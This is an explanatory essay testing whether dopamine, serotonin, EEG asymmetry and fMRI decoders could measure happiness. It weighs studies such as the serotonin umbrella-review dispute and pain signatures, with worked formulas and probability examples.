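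Researchers may not always need surgery to record dopamine. *Dynamics of dopamine transients in human olfactory epithelium during reward learning*, a preprint by Sands, Batten and colleagues (2026), reports fast dopamine recordings from the smell-sensing lining of the nose in healthy people. If other groups can repeat this, researchers will be able to run experiments with far more than four people. They would still have to find out whether dopamine in the nose rises and falls together with dopamine in the striatum.

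### From pleasure to wanting

In 1982, Roy Wise published the anhedonia hypothesis, the classic statement of the idea that dopamine produces pleasure. Anhedonia is the inability to feel pleasure, and Wise proposed that drugs that block dopamine receptors cause something like it. Liggins and colleagues describe the evidence that made this attractive. The drugs weakened the high that drug users got from amphetamine, left people with schizophrenia in a state of "psychic indifference", and made rats stop pressing levers for food.

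At low doses of the drugs, the rats pressed more than usual, and at higher doses they pressed more at first and less later. This counts against the objection that the drugs simply made it hard for the rats to move. An animal might behave this way if each reward had become weaker, working harder for a while to make up the difference and then giving up.

Lever pressing shows how hard an animal will work for food, but an animal might work hard for something it doesn't much enjoy. To measure enjoyment separately from effort, Kent Berridge and Terry Robinson used the taste reactivity test, in which researchers count an animal's facial reactions to tastes. Rats react differently to sweet and bitter tastes, and many of their reactions resemble those of monkeys and human babies. Rats that had lost their dopamine neurons still reacted to sugar as if they liked it. Blocking dopamine receptors with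 drugs didn't change these reactions either, although animals with low dopamine are less willing to work for a reward.

Berridge and Robinson concluded that dopamine produces "wanting" rather than "liking". They use "wanting" to mean the pull that a reward, or a cue for it, exerts on attention and effort, as when the smell of a bakery draws a hungry person. "Liking" is the pleasure of the reward itself, such as the pleasure of eating the bread. The two usually occur together, so separating them took an unusual experiment.

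Evidence from people, who can report pleasure, weakens the objection that the rats' facial expressions were just reflexes. Berridge writes in *Evolving Concepts of Emotion and Motivation* that when amphetamine or levodopa releases dopamine in people's nucleus accumbens, the size of the release is a good guide to how much more of the drug they want but a poor guide to how much they like it. Liggins and colleagues also describe experiments in which lowering people's dopamine made them less willing to work for drugs without reducing the pleasure they reported.

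Opioids, the brain's own morphine-like chemicals, are a better candidate for liking. Researchers have injected tiny amounts of opioid drugs into different parts of rats' brains and found small "hotspots" where the drugs increase pleased reactions to sugar. *Hedonic hotspot in rat olfactory tubercle* lists hotspots in parts of the nucleus accumbens, the ventral pallidum just behind it, and two regions of the cortex. *Exploring wanting and liking during positive human-animal interactions* explains that stimulating opioid receptors in the outer shell of the nucleus accumbens makes rats want more food, but increases liking only in one quarter of the inner part of that shell. A council that replaced its dopamine score with an opioid score would still have to specify where in the brain to measure.

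Human evidence on opioids is more limited. In *Pleasurable music activates cerebral µ-opioid receptors*, people reported more pleasure during a PET scan with music than during one without, along with an average of six bouts of chills. Fritz and colleagues summarise the study as finding that opioid-tracer binding in areas such as the nucleus accumbens increased with pleasurable music. If the brain's opioids had simply displaced the tracer, binding should have fallen. The scans suggest that the opioid system takes part in musical pleasure, but they don't directly measure how much opioid the listeners released.

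### Better or worse than expected

Wanting concerns what dopamine does to behaviour. Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague asked when dopamine neurons fire, and in 1997 they gave an answer that still shapes the field. The neurons respond to the reward prediction error,

reward prediction error = reward received − reward expected.

For events that unfold over time, the theory uses a slightly longer formula. Leaving out any discount for delay, it is

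δ = r + V(next) − V(now),

where r is the reward arriving at this moment and V is the total reward the animal expects from that point on. Suppose a light comes on at an unpredictable time and a drop of juice worth 1 follows. At first the monkey doesn't know what the light means, so V is 0 throughout and the juice produces an error of 1. After training, the light raises V from 0 to 1, so the error at the light is 0 + 1 − 0 = 1. When the juice comes, the error is 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to come, the error is 0 + 0 − 1 = −1.

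Recordings from macaques matched this closely. *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors* reports that between 55 and 80 per cent of the dopamine neurons fired more after an unexpected reward or a cue that predicted one. They fired less when an expected reward failed to arrive, and their firing did not change when it arrived as expected. In the human nose recordings, the peak in dopamine also moved from the reward to the cue that predicted it as people learned.

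People also form expectations about how others will treat them. Another preprint, *Single neurons in the human substantia nigra encode social learning signals* (Davis, Perl and colleagues, 2026), reports recordings from surgery patients playing a repeated ultimatum game. Probable dopamine neurons tracked whether an offer was better or worse than the patient had come to expect, especially when the other player seemed to be human.

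The theory makes dopamine bursts awkward to use as a measure of wellbeing, because a pleasure that arrives exactly as expected produces no burst, however good it is.

### An equation for momentary happiness

Prediction errors might still matter to how people feel. Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2014), in *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, tested this with 26 volunteers in an fMRI scanner. Each volunteer made 150 choices between a sure amount of money and a gamble with two equally likely outcomes. After every two or three choices they moved a slider to show how happy they were at that moment, which the researchers converted to a scale from 0 to 100. This equation fitted the ratings best:

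Happiness(t) = w₀ + w₁ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ CRⱼ + w₂ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ EVⱼ + w₃ Σ γᵗ⁻ʲ RPEⱼ

Each sum runs over all the trials j up to the present one, t. CR is the sure amount, if the person chose it. EV is the gamble's expected value, or average payoff, if the person chose to gamble instead. RPE is the reward prediction error, the gamble's outcome minus EV. The weights w₁, w₂ and w₃ give the effect of each on happiness, and w₀ is the person's baseline. The forgetting factor γ, between 0 and 1, makes older events count for less. It averaged 0.61, so a pound won five trials ago had 0.61⁵, or about 8 per cent, of the effect of a pound won just now.

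The equation explained 47 per cent of the variation in an average volunteer's ratings, though the figure varied considerably between people. The same pattern appeared among 18,420 people who played a version of the game on their phones for points. A preregistered replication by Vanhasbroeck and colleagues in 2021 mostly confirmed the results, according to *A computational and neural model of momentary subjective well-being*, an entry in FORRT's database of replications. The volunteers in the scanner gained money as they played but did not become happier. Their average rating was 60 at the start and 54 at the end, a difference that could be due to chance.

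To see how the equation works, suppose Ann and Ben each win £10 on a gamble. Ann's gamble would have cost her £8 if she had lost, so its expected value was £1 and her prediction error is £9. Ben's would have paid £8 at worst, so its expected value was £9 and his prediction error is £1. Let w₂ be 2 points per pound and w₃ be 3 points per pound. I.e., expectation counts for less than surprise, as it did in the experiments, although these particular weights are invented. The win then adds

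Ann: 2 × 1 + 3 × 9 = 29 points,

Ben: 2 × 9 + 3 × 1 = 21 points.

Both have the same £10, but Ann is 8 points happier because she expected less. However, low expectations also make people less happy while they wait, so it isn't always best to expect the worst. In one of the experiments, Rutledge and colleagues hid the results of about half of the gambles, and people were happier after choosing a gamble with good prospects even if they never learned the result. While Ann and Ben are waiting, their expectations alone add 2 points to her happiness and 18 to his, so she is 16 points less happy than he is. If the wait is long, as it is with a job application, Ben may well be happier overall.

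Rutledge and colleagues point out that, according to the equation, if an airline first warned of a 50 per cent chance of a six-hour delay and then announced a one-hour delay, the average passenger should end up happier overall than with no news at all. The equation may not hold for flight delays, since the prizes in the scanner were never more than £3. But the example shows how an official could improve momentary happiness without improving the service.

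The equation contains no measurement of dopamine. It is linked to dopamine through prediction errors, which appear both in the equation and in the firing of dopamine neurons. The scans add a little support, since activity in the lower part of the striatum during the choices and outcomes correlated with the ratings that followed. But the researchers found no significant evidence that the events affected the ratings through this activity, and activity there did not correlate with people's happiness at the moment they were asked how they felt.

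Later work also suggests that the reward prediction error may not always be the right quantity. In *Momentary subjective well-being depends on learning and not reward* (Blain and Rutledge, 2020), 75 people bet on races between two cars. The screen showed a random prize for each car, but people had to learn from experience which car was more likely to win. Their happiness depended on how surprising their car's win or loss was, and not on how far the prize exceeded its expected value, which suggests that they cared most about what they were trying to learn.

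### What happens when people take levodopa

If dopamine caused pleasure directly, levodopa, a drug that raises dopamine, should improve mood. Liggins and colleagues gave 48 healthy volunteers either a placebo or one of two doses of levodopa and asked about their mood four times over the afternoon. Neither dose improved it. The researchers also tabulated earlier studies of drugs that act fairly selectively on dopamine. None reported a rise in positive mood, and a few reported a fall. Stimulants such as amphetamine do reliably lift mood, but they also raise other neurotransmitters.

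The researchers did not measure how much dopamine the levodopa produced, and with 16 people in each group they could have missed a small benefit. But the largest difference they saw was that people on levodopa became more tired.

Levodopa does seem to change how people respond to particular events. In *Dopaminergic Modulation of Decision Making and Subjective Well-Being*, Rutledge, Skandali and colleagues (2015) had people play a similar gambling game once on levodopa and once on a placebo. According to Society for Neuroscience's *High Levels of Dopamine May Lead to Increased Risk-Taking* (2015), on levodopa the 30 participants took more risks for possible gains, but not to avoid possible losses. They were also happier after small wins. On the placebo, large wins made them happier than small ones, while on levodopa both made them equally happy. This is evidence that dopamine affects feeling,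 but it is discouraging for a dopamine meter, because the extra dopamine made people's happiness a worse guide to how much they had won.

Raising dopamine also changes how much pleasure people expect. In Sharot and colleagues' *Dopamine Enhances Expectation of Pleasure in Humans*, people imagined some future events under levodopa and others under a placebo. The next day, their expected happiness had risen only for the events they had imagined under levodopa. A person can look forward to a holiday more without enjoying it more, so this result fits an effect on wanting at least as well as an effect on liking.

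Evidence from music counts against the view that dopamine has nothing to do with liking. Ferreri and colleagues, in *Dopamine modulates the reward experiences elicited by music* (2019), gave 27 people levodopa, risperidone (which blocks dopamine receptors) and a placebo in separate sessions. Neither the participants nor the experimenters knew which was which. Compared with the placebo, levodopa increased both people's pleasure in the music and their motivation to hear it, and risperidone reduced both. This is much stronger evidence than a correlation, because the researchers changed dopamine themselves, in both directions and in the same people.

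This result is difficult to reconcile with the rat experiments, in which reactions to sugar did not depend on dopamine. A summary of the study from ICREA, a Catalan research institution, suggests that dopamine may play a different or additional role in abstract pleasures such as music. That seems plausible, because much of the enjoyment of music comes from anticipating what will happen next, and dopamine is closely involved in anticipation. Risperidone also blocks some serotonin receptors, so dopamine may not explain all of the reduction. Ferreri told PsyPost that "we cannot conclude that taking dopamine will increase your musical pleasure".

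Drug euphoria is the other main piece of contrary evidence. Liggins and colleagues acknowledge that in some studies, people whose striatum released more dopamine after taking a drug also reported stronger positive effects. Among people taking antipsychotic drugs, those with more of their D2 dopamine receptors blocked tended to have lower mood. But most attempts to reduce the pleasure of a drug by lowering dopamine have failed. If dopamine caused the euphoria, these attempts should have succeeded more often. Dopamine and euphoria may be correlated because the drug also releases something else, such as opioids, that causes the euphoria.

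The evidence probably rules out the view that more dopamine means more pleasure, but dopamine could still add to some pleasures, especially those that depend on anticipation or surprise.

### What a dopamine reading can indicate

Suppose the council built its park and could somehow record fast dopamine signals from the nucleus accumbens of a woman who walks there every morning. A burst on the first morning might mean that the park was nicer than she expected, or only that something surprised her. In *Striatal dopamine signals errors in prediction across different informational domains*, rats' dopamine responded when one neutral cue unexpectedly followed another, although neither cue was linked to a reward.

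By the hundredth morning she knows what the park is like. If the prediction-error theory is right, the dopamine burst has moved to the first sign that she is about to go, such as the sight of her walking shoes, and it will shrink there too if she goes at the same time every day. She may love the park as much as ever, but a cinema with an unpredictable programme could get a higher dopamine score for years, even if she enjoyed it less.

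Dopamine recordings could still help answer narrower questions, such as whether a person has learned to expect something good from a cue, or whether the sight of a cigarette packet makes someone who is trying to quit want to smoke. They might also help doctors understand why a patient no longer makes an effort to do things he still enjoys when someone else arranges them. In each case, the researcher or doctor would also need to ask the person how it felt, because the same burst of dopamine can accompany pleasure, craving or surprise.

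## Testing serotonin as a measure of mood

Researchers still disagree about whether depressed people are short of serotonin, and nearly all the readings they can take are indirect. Serotonin's reputation as a measure of mood comes mainly from medicine. Doctors treat depression with drugs that act on serotonin, and many people have concluded that depression is a shortage of it. If they were right, a serotonin reading might show how a person feels.

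### What the available tests measure

Researchers have no reliable way to measure the serotonin between a living person's brain cells, apart from work such as the electrode recordings made during brain surgery in 2024. Langley, Armand and colleagues (2023) note in *Chronic escitalopram in healthy volunteers has specific effects on reinforcement sensitivity*, a trial of an antidepressant, that they must therefore infer how the drug affects this serotonin.

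A blood test is the easiest substitute, but the brain holds only 1 or 2 per cent of the body's serotonin, according to *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*. Most of the serotonin in blood is inside platelets, the cell fragments that form clots. Platelets absorb it using the serotonin transporter, the protein that brain cells also use to clear serotonin from the gaps between them. The most common antidepressants, selective serotonin reuptake inhibitors (SSRIs), block this protein, so they can deplete the serotonin in platelets while raising it between brain cells. Moncrieff, Cooper and colleagues (2022), in *The serotonin theory of depression*, describe three large studies of women past the menopause, in which those on antidepressants had less serotonin in their plasma, the liquid part of blood, whether or not they were depressed. If a council tested its residents' blood, the results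 might mostly reflect who was taking antidepressants.

Spinal fluid is in closer contact with the brain than blood is. Because the body breaks serotonin down quickly, researchers measure one of its breakdown products, 5-HIAA, in the fluid. Taking a sample requires a needle in the spine and carries some risk, so large studies are rare. As with dopamine, a sample doesn't show which brain region was involved or when. It also doesn't show whether the serotonin ever carried a signal, since neurons break down some serotonin without releasing it.

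PET scans can estimate the number of serotonin transporters or receptors in a brain region, but not the amount of serotonin. The same result can be consistent with more serotonin or less. A patient with few transporters may have more serotonin between her cells than other people do, because transporters clear it away. Or she may have few transporters because she has fewer serotonin neurons, and so less serotonin.

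Scans of the 5-HT1A receptor, the serotonin receptor that depression researchers have studied most, are just as ambiguous. Some of these receptors limit serotonin release from the neurons they are on, so having fewer would mean more serotonin. Jauhar, Arnone and colleagues (2023) point out in *A leaky umbrella has little value* that most are instead on receiving cells, where having fewer would mean a weaker signal. They add that depressed people tend to show less tracer binding than others when researchers calculate it with a simple method, and more when they use a method that requires blood from an artery.

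Researchers can also try to change serotonin instead of measuring it. The body makes serotonin from tryptophan, an amino acid in food. In a tryptophan-depletion experiment, volunteers drink a mixture of amino acids without tryptophan, and their serotonin should fall within five to seven hours. The experiment can test whether serotonin affects mood, but it doesn't measure anyone's serotonin, and researchers are unsure how reliably the drink lowers serotonin in the brain.

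### How low serotonin came to explain low mood

In the 1950s, doctors noticed that some patients became depressed on reserpine. The drug depletes monoamines, a group of chemicals that includes serotonin, dopamine and noradrenaline. Drugs that raised monoamines relieved depression. In 1965 Joseph Schildkraut proposed that depressed people have too little noradrenaline. *Fifty years on* (Jauhar, Cowen and Browning, 2023) credits the British psychiatrist Alec Coppen with first proposing serotonin instead, in 1967. At the time, nobody could directly study the chemistry of a living human brain.

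The serotonin theory became famous in the 1990s, when SSRIs came into use. Moncrieff and colleagues cite surveys suggesting that at least 80 per cent of the public now believe it is established that a "chemical imbalance" causes depression. But researchers had already found problems with the theory. *Serotonin and Depression* reports that very large doses of tryptophan, which greatly increase serotonin in the brain, did not relieve depression.

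### The 2022 review and its critics

Moncrieff and colleagues conducted an umbrella review of 17 publications, most of them meta-analyses, which pool the results of many studies. Depressed people had normal levels of 5-HIAA in their spinal fluid. Scans showed weak signs that they had fewer transporters and 5-HT1A receptors, which, unless past medication explained it, would suggest more serotonin, not less. Tryptophan depletion had no effect on most healthy volunteers, and the largest genetic studies found no link between depression and the transporter gene. The team concluded that there was no convincing evidence that low serotonin causes or even accompanies depression.

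They rated their certainty as high for the genetic results, moderate for blood and spinal fluid, and very low for the scans and depletion experiments. Their most certain results are therefore about genes, which are a poor guide to how much serotonin a brain is currently releasing.

Jauhar and colleagues replied that the review used unsound methods and left out important evidence. *Is the serotonin hypothesis/theory of depression still relevant* makes a similar complaint about how the team chose its studies. Much of the dispute is about tryptophan depletion, where both sides rely on a 2007 meta-analysis by Ruhé and colleagues. It gives the effect on mood as Hedges' g, which is roughly the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation, the typical spread of individual scores. These are its results for experiments in which the same people took both the depleting drink and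 a sham one:

| Volunteers | Sample size | Effect on mood (g) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Healthy, no family history of depression | 259 | −0.19 | −0.43 to 0.05 |
| Healthy, family history of depression | 75 | −0.56 | −1.00 to −0.13 |
| Recovered from depression, on antidepressants | 83 | −0.49 | −0.89 to −0.10 |
| Recovered from depression, no medication | 97 | −1.90 | −3.02 to −0.78 |

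Jauhar and colleagues emphasise the large drop among recovered patients who were not taking medication, though they acknowledge that it shrinks to −1.06 without one possible outlier. They conclude that serotonin plays a role in people who are vulnerable to depression. Moncrieff replies that depletion doesn't depress people who aren't prone to depression, and she considers its effect on them the real test of the theory.

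Someone who wants to measure mood does not have to settle this argument. If the same drink barely affects one person's mood and badly lowers another's, a given fall in serotonin does not correspond to a fixed fall in mood. The drink might lower serotonin more in some people than in others, but nobody can check this without measuring serotonin directly.

Jauhar and colleagues also point out that depressed people have less tryptophan in their blood, with a g of −0.45 overall and −0.84 among people not taking medication. Even the larger difference leaves a lot of overlap. If the levels in both groups follow bell curves, the chance that a randomly chosen healthy person has more tryptophan than a randomly chosen depressed person is

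P = Φ(d / √(s₁² + s₂²)),

where d is the difference between the averages, s₁ and s₂ are the standard deviations, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below x. Measured in standard deviations, d is 0.84 and s₁ and s₂ are both 1, so P is Φ(0.59), or about 72 per cent. A council that used tryptophan to guess which of two residents was depressed would be wrong more than a quarter of the time, and the effect of a new park on mood is probably much smaller than the difference between being depressed and being well.

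### A scan of serotonin release

A newer kind of PET scan comes closer to measuring serotonin itself. In *Brain Serotonin Release Is Reduced in Patients With Depression*, Erritzoe, Godlewska and colleagues used a tracer that serotonin displaces from another of its receptors, 5-HT2A. They scanned 20 healthy volunteers and 17 people with depression who were not taking antidepressants. They then gave everyone amphetamine, which makes neurons release serotonin, and scanned them again three hours later. The tracer's binding in the frontal cortex fell by an average of 15 per cent in the healthy group and 6.5 per cent in the depressed group (p = 0.041), which suggests that the depressed people released less serotonin.

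The researchers, four of whom also signed the reply to Moncrieff, called this "clear evidence" of a serotonin problem in depression. Fried (2022), a psychologist, objected that five of the 17 patients also had Parkinson's disease and that the difference was statistically significant only after the researchers excluded one patient. The patients were also, on average, 12 years older than the healthy volunteers. The result justifies repeating the study with more people, but it is too fragile to settle the dispute.

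Even if the result is taken at face value, the scan separates the two groups poorly. The standard deviations were 14 percentage points in the healthy group and 20 in the depressed group, so the same formula gives P = Φ(8.5 / √(14² + 20²)), or about 64 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for guessing.

Two other results make it harder to treat the scan as a measure of mood. According to the journal publisher's press release, *New support for a serotonin deficit in depression* (2022), the groups did not differ significantly before they took amphetamine. People with more severe depression also did not release less serotonin than people with milder depression, although a measure of mood should give lower readings for people who feel worse. The scan also measures how much serotonin a brain can release on amphetamine, which may differ from how much it releases on an ordinary day. *Visual stimuli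 induce serotonin release in occipital cortex* (Hansen, Lindberg and colleagues, 2020) reports that looking at things can also cause serotonin release, so release is not specific to mood.

Researchers have continued to study serotonin since then, but many no longer expect it alone to explain depression. *Neural signaling mechanisms in depression*, a 2026 review, describes the current version of the theory as one in which serotonin, noradrenaline and dopamine signalling are all impaired. If that is right, measuring serotonin alone would miss part of the problem even in depressed people.

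### From a drug that works to a measure of mood

SSRIs act on serotonin and relieve depression, but this doesn't prove the popular claim that depression is a lack of serotonin and that a person's serotonin therefore shows how they feel. A treatment can work without replacing something that was missing, as ice does for a sprained ankle. Even if depression were a lack of serotonin, more serotonin might not make a healthy person happier. A lack of iron makes people tired, but extra iron doesn't give energy to someone who already has enough.

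Experiments with healthy people suggest that serotonin can change without a matching change in mood. *Dissociable effects of acute SSRI (escitalopram) on executive, learning and emotional functions* found that a single dose of the SSRI escitalopram did not significantly change most of the mood ratings that volunteers gave. They reported more excitement, but this had worn off by the end of the session.

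Another difficulty is that SSRIs start blocking serotonin transporters within hours, but patients usually wait weeks to feel better. *From Serotonin to Neuroplasticity* treats this delay as evidence against the low-serotonin theory. The delay is inconclusive evidence, though. Langley and colleagues cite a meta-analysis in which serotonin fell during the first week on an SSRI and rose over the next two, which fits a slow recovery better than an immediate rise would. But Moncrieff and colleagues cite animal studies in which serotonin was low after prolonged treatment. A patient's serotonin might therefore fall, rise and fall again while her mood steadily improved. SSRIs may work through slower changes in the connections between neurons, which some evidence suggests appear only after two or three weeks.

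Some of the relief may also come from feeling less of everything. Patients on SSRIs often report emotional blunting, a dulling of pleasant feelings as well as unpleasant ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a drug shrinks every feeling to a third of its size. A man who would have rated three days at −6, −6 and +6 now rates them −2, −2 and +2, so his average rises from −2 to about −0.7, even though his good day is worse. A woman who would have rated her days at +6, +6 and −6 sees her average fall from +2 to about +0.7. The same drug could therefore improve a depressed person's average mood while lowering a cheerful person's.

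Langley and colleagues tested 66 healthy volunteers after at least three weeks on either escitalopram or a placebo. In two learning games, rewards and penalties had less influence on the choices of people taking escitalopram. In one game, they were less likely to repeat a choice that had just been rewarded. The researchers suggest this may help explain emotional blunting, but they did not show that the volunteers felt blunted. On the questionnaires, which covered depression and anxiety, the groups differed only in that people on escitalopram had more trouble reaching orgasm.

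In *Computational modelling and neural correlates of reinforcement learning following three-week escitalopram*, 64 healthy volunteers took escitalopram or a placebo for about three weeks. Those who took the drug learned less from punishment, so serotonin may affect how strongly people respond to events without determining how happy they are.

### Serotonin genes and happy nations

Researchers have also considered serotonin when explaining why some countries are happier than others. Proto and Oswald (2015), in *National Happiness and Genetic Distance*, used data on 131 countries to explore whether genes partly explain why Denmark regularly ranks as the happiest rich country, and why such rankings persist after researchers allow for income. Countries whose populations were genetically closer to Denmark's tended to be happier. Happier countries also had fewer people with the short version of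 5-HTTLPR, a stretch of DNA that affects how much serotonin transporter the body makes. Americans tended to be happier if their ancestors came from countries that are happy today, even after the researchers allowed for income and religion.

The gene variant was a reasonable candidate at the time because earlier studies had linked the short version to depression. But that link fits badly with the idea that low serotonin means low mood. *Antidepressant treatment response is modulated by genetic and environmental factors* reports that people with two long copies produce 1.4 to 1.7 times as much of the RNA used to make the transporter as people with at least one short copy. People with a short copy should therefore clear serotonin more slowly and have more of it between their cells, which is also the intended effect of SSRIs.

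Richard Border and colleagues then tested the link to depression in far larger samples, of between 62,138 and 443,264 people. *No Support for Historical Candidate Gene or Candidate Gene-by-Interaction Hypotheses* (2019) examined 18 genes that researchers had often proposed as causes of depression and found no clear evidence for any of them. As a group, these genes were no more closely associated with depression than other genes were. For 5-HTTLPR, Moncrieff and colleagues report an odds ratio of 1.000 among 115,257 people, meaning the variant made no difference to the odds of having had depression. It also did not make people more vulnerable to the effects of childhood trauma.

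This removes the main reason for thinking that the short version makes a country less happy, which was that it seemed to make individuals more depressed. The correlation between countries could still be real, because countries with similar genes often share a history, a climate and ways of answering surveys, any of which might affect reported happiness.

Border's results also don't rule out genetic effects on mood. In University of Colorado Boulder's *Do depression genes exist* (2019), Matthew Keller, the study's senior author, said that depression is heritable, but through a great many variants with tiny effects. The study measured depression, so it did not directly test whether the variant slightly affects healthy people's life satisfaction. It also did not measure serotonin, which could affect mood even if this variant does not, because the brain may compensate for a small inherited difference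 in transporters.

Even if the gene did affect happiness, it could not help the council choose between a park and a car park, because the residents would have the same genes either way.

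## Testing brain-activity patterns against reported feelings

Researchers can look for brain activity that matches feelings without deciding in advance which chemical matters. They record activity across much of the brain, ask people how they feel, and have a computer find the pattern that best matches the answers. The resulting statistical model, called a brain decoder, estimates what someone feels from their brain activity. Decoders track pain fairly well and have tracked mood in a few patients. But researchers usually train them on self-reports, so it is unclear how a decoder could show that a self-report is wrong.

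### How to build a decoder

Suppose 50 volunteers watch short films in a scanner and rate how pleasant each one is from 0 to 100. For every film, the scanner gives an activity value at each of thousands of points in the brain. In the simplest kind of decoder, the predicted rating is a weighted sum,

predicted rating = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ,

where x₁ is the activity at the first point, w₁ is the weight for that point, and b is a constant. The computer chooses the weights that bring the predictions closest to the ratings. With only two points, a constant of 50, weights of 10 and −5, and activity of 3 and 2, the prediction would be 50 + 30 − 10 = 70.

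A decoder with thousands of weights can fit a few hundred ratings perfectly even if the brain activity has nothing to do with pleasure. Researchers therefore test it on data they held back from training. The easiest test is to predict another rating from a volunteer whose data helped train the decoder. Predicting a stranger's ratings is harder, as is predicting how people feel over dinner when all the training data came from films. If accuracy falls sharply in new people or settings, the decoder was probably relying on something specific to the old ones.

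A decoder can pass these tests and still measure the wrong thing. Delightful films hold people's attention and excite them more than dull films do, so a decoder trained only on those two kinds might detect attention or arousal (being alert and worked up) rather than pleasure. Testing it on frightening films would show whether it detects arousal, because they are arousing without being pleasant. An absorbing but joyless task, such as counting red cars in traffic footage, would do the same for attention.

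Other influences on the brain are harder to rule out. *Functional brain connectivity changes associated with day-to-day fluctuations in affective states* cites evidence that correlations in activity between brain regions also vary with attention, hormone levels and the time of day. If a volunteer is always happier in the evening, a decoder trained on her scans might be detecting the time of day rather than her mood.

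### From brain activity back to pleasure

People often skip these tests and infer a feeling directly from activity in a brain region. For example, they know that a region is active when people enjoy themselves, see activity there during an advert, and conclude that the viewer enjoyed the advert. Neuroscientists call this reverse inference. The strength of the inference depends on how often the region is active when people aren't feeling pleasure, and on how common pleasure is to begin with.

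Suppose a region is active in 70 per cent of pleasant moments and 30 per cent of other moments, and 20 per cent of all moments are pleasant. Out of 1,000 moments, 200 are pleasant, and the region is active in 140 of them. It is also active in 240 of the other 800. Bayes' theorem gives the chance that a moment is pleasant, given that the region is active:

P(pleasant | active) = (0.7 × 0.2) / (0.7 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.8) = 0.14 / 0.38 ≈ 37%.

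The activity is some evidence of pleasure because it raises the probability from 20 to 37 per cent, but the moment is still probably not pleasant. In a laboratory where half of the films are pleasant, the same activity would make pleasure 70 per cent likely. A researcher who inferred pleasure from this activity could therefore do well in the laboratory but be wrong most of the time outside it, even though the brain responds in the same way.

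A pattern spread over many regions can indicate pleasure more reliably if fewer other states produce it. If the pattern appeared in only 5 per cent of the moments that were not pleasant, seeing it would make pleasure about 78 per cent likely.

### Comparing the left and right sides of the brain

The psychologist Richard Davidson and his colleagues used frontal asymmetry, a much simpler signal than a pattern across the whole brain. Researchers measure it with electroencephalography (EEG), which records voltages through electrodes on the scalp. The recordings include alpha waves, which repeat 8 to 13 times a second and tend to be stronger where the cortex is less active. Researchers subtract the strength of alpha waves at the left front of the head from their strength at the right, so a positive score suggests that the left side is more active.

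In *Making a Life Worth Living*, Davidson's team gave questionnaires to 84 right-handed adults aged 57 to 60 and then recorded their EEG at rest. People with relatively more activity on the left reported more hedonic wellbeing, which concerns feelings, and more eudaimonic wellbeing, which concerns purpose and personal growth. In *Living, and thinking about it* (2005), the psychologist Daniel Kahneman called frontal asymmetry, the left-right difference in frontal brain activity, the most promising physiological indicator of how people feel from moment to moment. He thought a portable instrument for measuring it, something like Edgeworth's hedonimeter, was technically feasible.

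Other groups got mixed results from early on. *Frontal EEG Asymmetry of Mood*, a short review, lists several studies that found no link with mood and one that found no link with wellbeing. *Depression, anxiety, and resting frontal EEG asymmetry* (2006), a meta-analysis, still found moderate effects for depression and for anxiety. Larger analyses since then have given much less support for a link.

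*Resting Frontal EEG Asymmetry and Personality Traits* (Kuper, Käckenmester and Wacker, 2019) combined 79 samples totalling 5,700 participants. Asymmetry explained less than 0.4 per cent of the variation in either extraversion or neuroticism, a correlation of at most about 0.06. If both measures follow bell curves, someone who used asymmetry to guess which of two people was more extraverted would be right about 52 per cent of the time. According to EJP Blog's *A conversation with Niclas Kuper*, the extraversion measures included some of how often people feel positive emotions, and the true effect could be zero because journals are more likely to publish studies that find an effect.

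For depression, *No relationship between frontal alpha asymmetry and depressive disorders* (Kołodziej, Magnuski and colleagues, 2021) reports 270 reasonable analyses of recordings from 388 people in five studies. Only 13 of the analyses gave a significant result, and chance alone would be expected to produce 13 or 14 at the usual 5 per cent threshold.

In *Electroencephalography Correlates of Well-Being Using a Low-Cost Wearable System*, Cannard, Wahbeh and Delorme (2021) used a cheap headset, much like the device Kahneman had in mind, to look for brain activity linked to wellbeing itself in 230 people. They found no link with frontal asymmetry. Further back in the brain, people with higher wellbeing had relatively less activity on the left than on the right. But the study tested several regions and types of brain wave, so other researchers would need to find the same link before anyone relied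 on it.

These studies compared people at rest, whereas Kahneman wanted to follow one person's feelings through the day. Kuper also thinks that researchers should now measure asymmetry while something is happening to people. However, in *The role of asymmetric frontal cortical activity in emotion-related phenomena*, Harmon-Jones, Gable and Peterson review evidence, mainly from studies of anger, that left frontal activity goes with the urge to approach something, whether the feeling is pleasant or unpleasant. If they are right, a moment-by-moment measure could give the same score to a driver who wants to get out and shout at a cyclist and to one who is eager to get to a party.

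Researchers have also struggled to separate reward from surprise in EEG recordings. In 2005, Hajcak and colleagues studied two brief brain responses to the results of a guessing game. The feedback-related negativity was larger after bad results, whether or not people expected them, and the P300 was larger after unexpected results, whether good or bad. Several laboratories repeated the experiment for *Revisiting the electrophysiological correlates of valence and expectancy in reward processing* (2025). This time, the feedback-related negativity distinguished wins from losses most strongly when the result was unexpected. The P300 was largest after rewards, so earlier studies that used it to measure surprise may have been measuring reward.

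### A brain pattern for pain

Pain is easier to study than happiness because researchers can cause it safely, control its strength and ask about it seconds later. Wager and colleagues (2013), in *An fMRI-based neurologic signature of physical pain*, trained a decoder on fMRI scans taken while a device heated healthy people's skin. The decoder scores a new scan with a weighted sum of the brain activity it shows, as slides from the National Academies illustrate. The score rose steadily with the heat across six temperatures. The decoder also worked on new people without earlier scans of them.

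*Distinct Brain Systems Mediate the Effects of Nociceptive Input and Self-Regulation* reports that a pattern of brain activity called the pain signature distinguished pain from harmless warmth, from waiting for pain and from remembering pain in 90 to 100 per cent of the people tested. The signature followed the pain people reported more closely than it followed the heat. Remifentanil, an opioid painkiller, reduced it substantially.

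Heartbreak was a harder test, because social rejection activates many of the same regions as physical pain. Wager's team used scans of people looking at a picture of a former partner who had rejected them. With a single cut-off score for everyone, the signature correctly identified 85 per cent of cases of physical pain and 73 per cent of cases of social pain. At those rates, if 100 people had burnt themselves and 900 had just been left by their partners, the signature would flag 85 of the burnt and 243 of the heartbroken as being in physical pain, and would be right about only a quarter of them. It did better, with 95 per cent accuracy, when the researchers used it to judge which of two scans showed more pain.

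*'I See Your Pain'*, a commentary for doctors, reports that the signature responded no differently to a former partner than to a friend. A decoder for physical pain should behave this way, but it also means that a council could not use the signature to measure suffering in general, because it would miss grief and loneliness.

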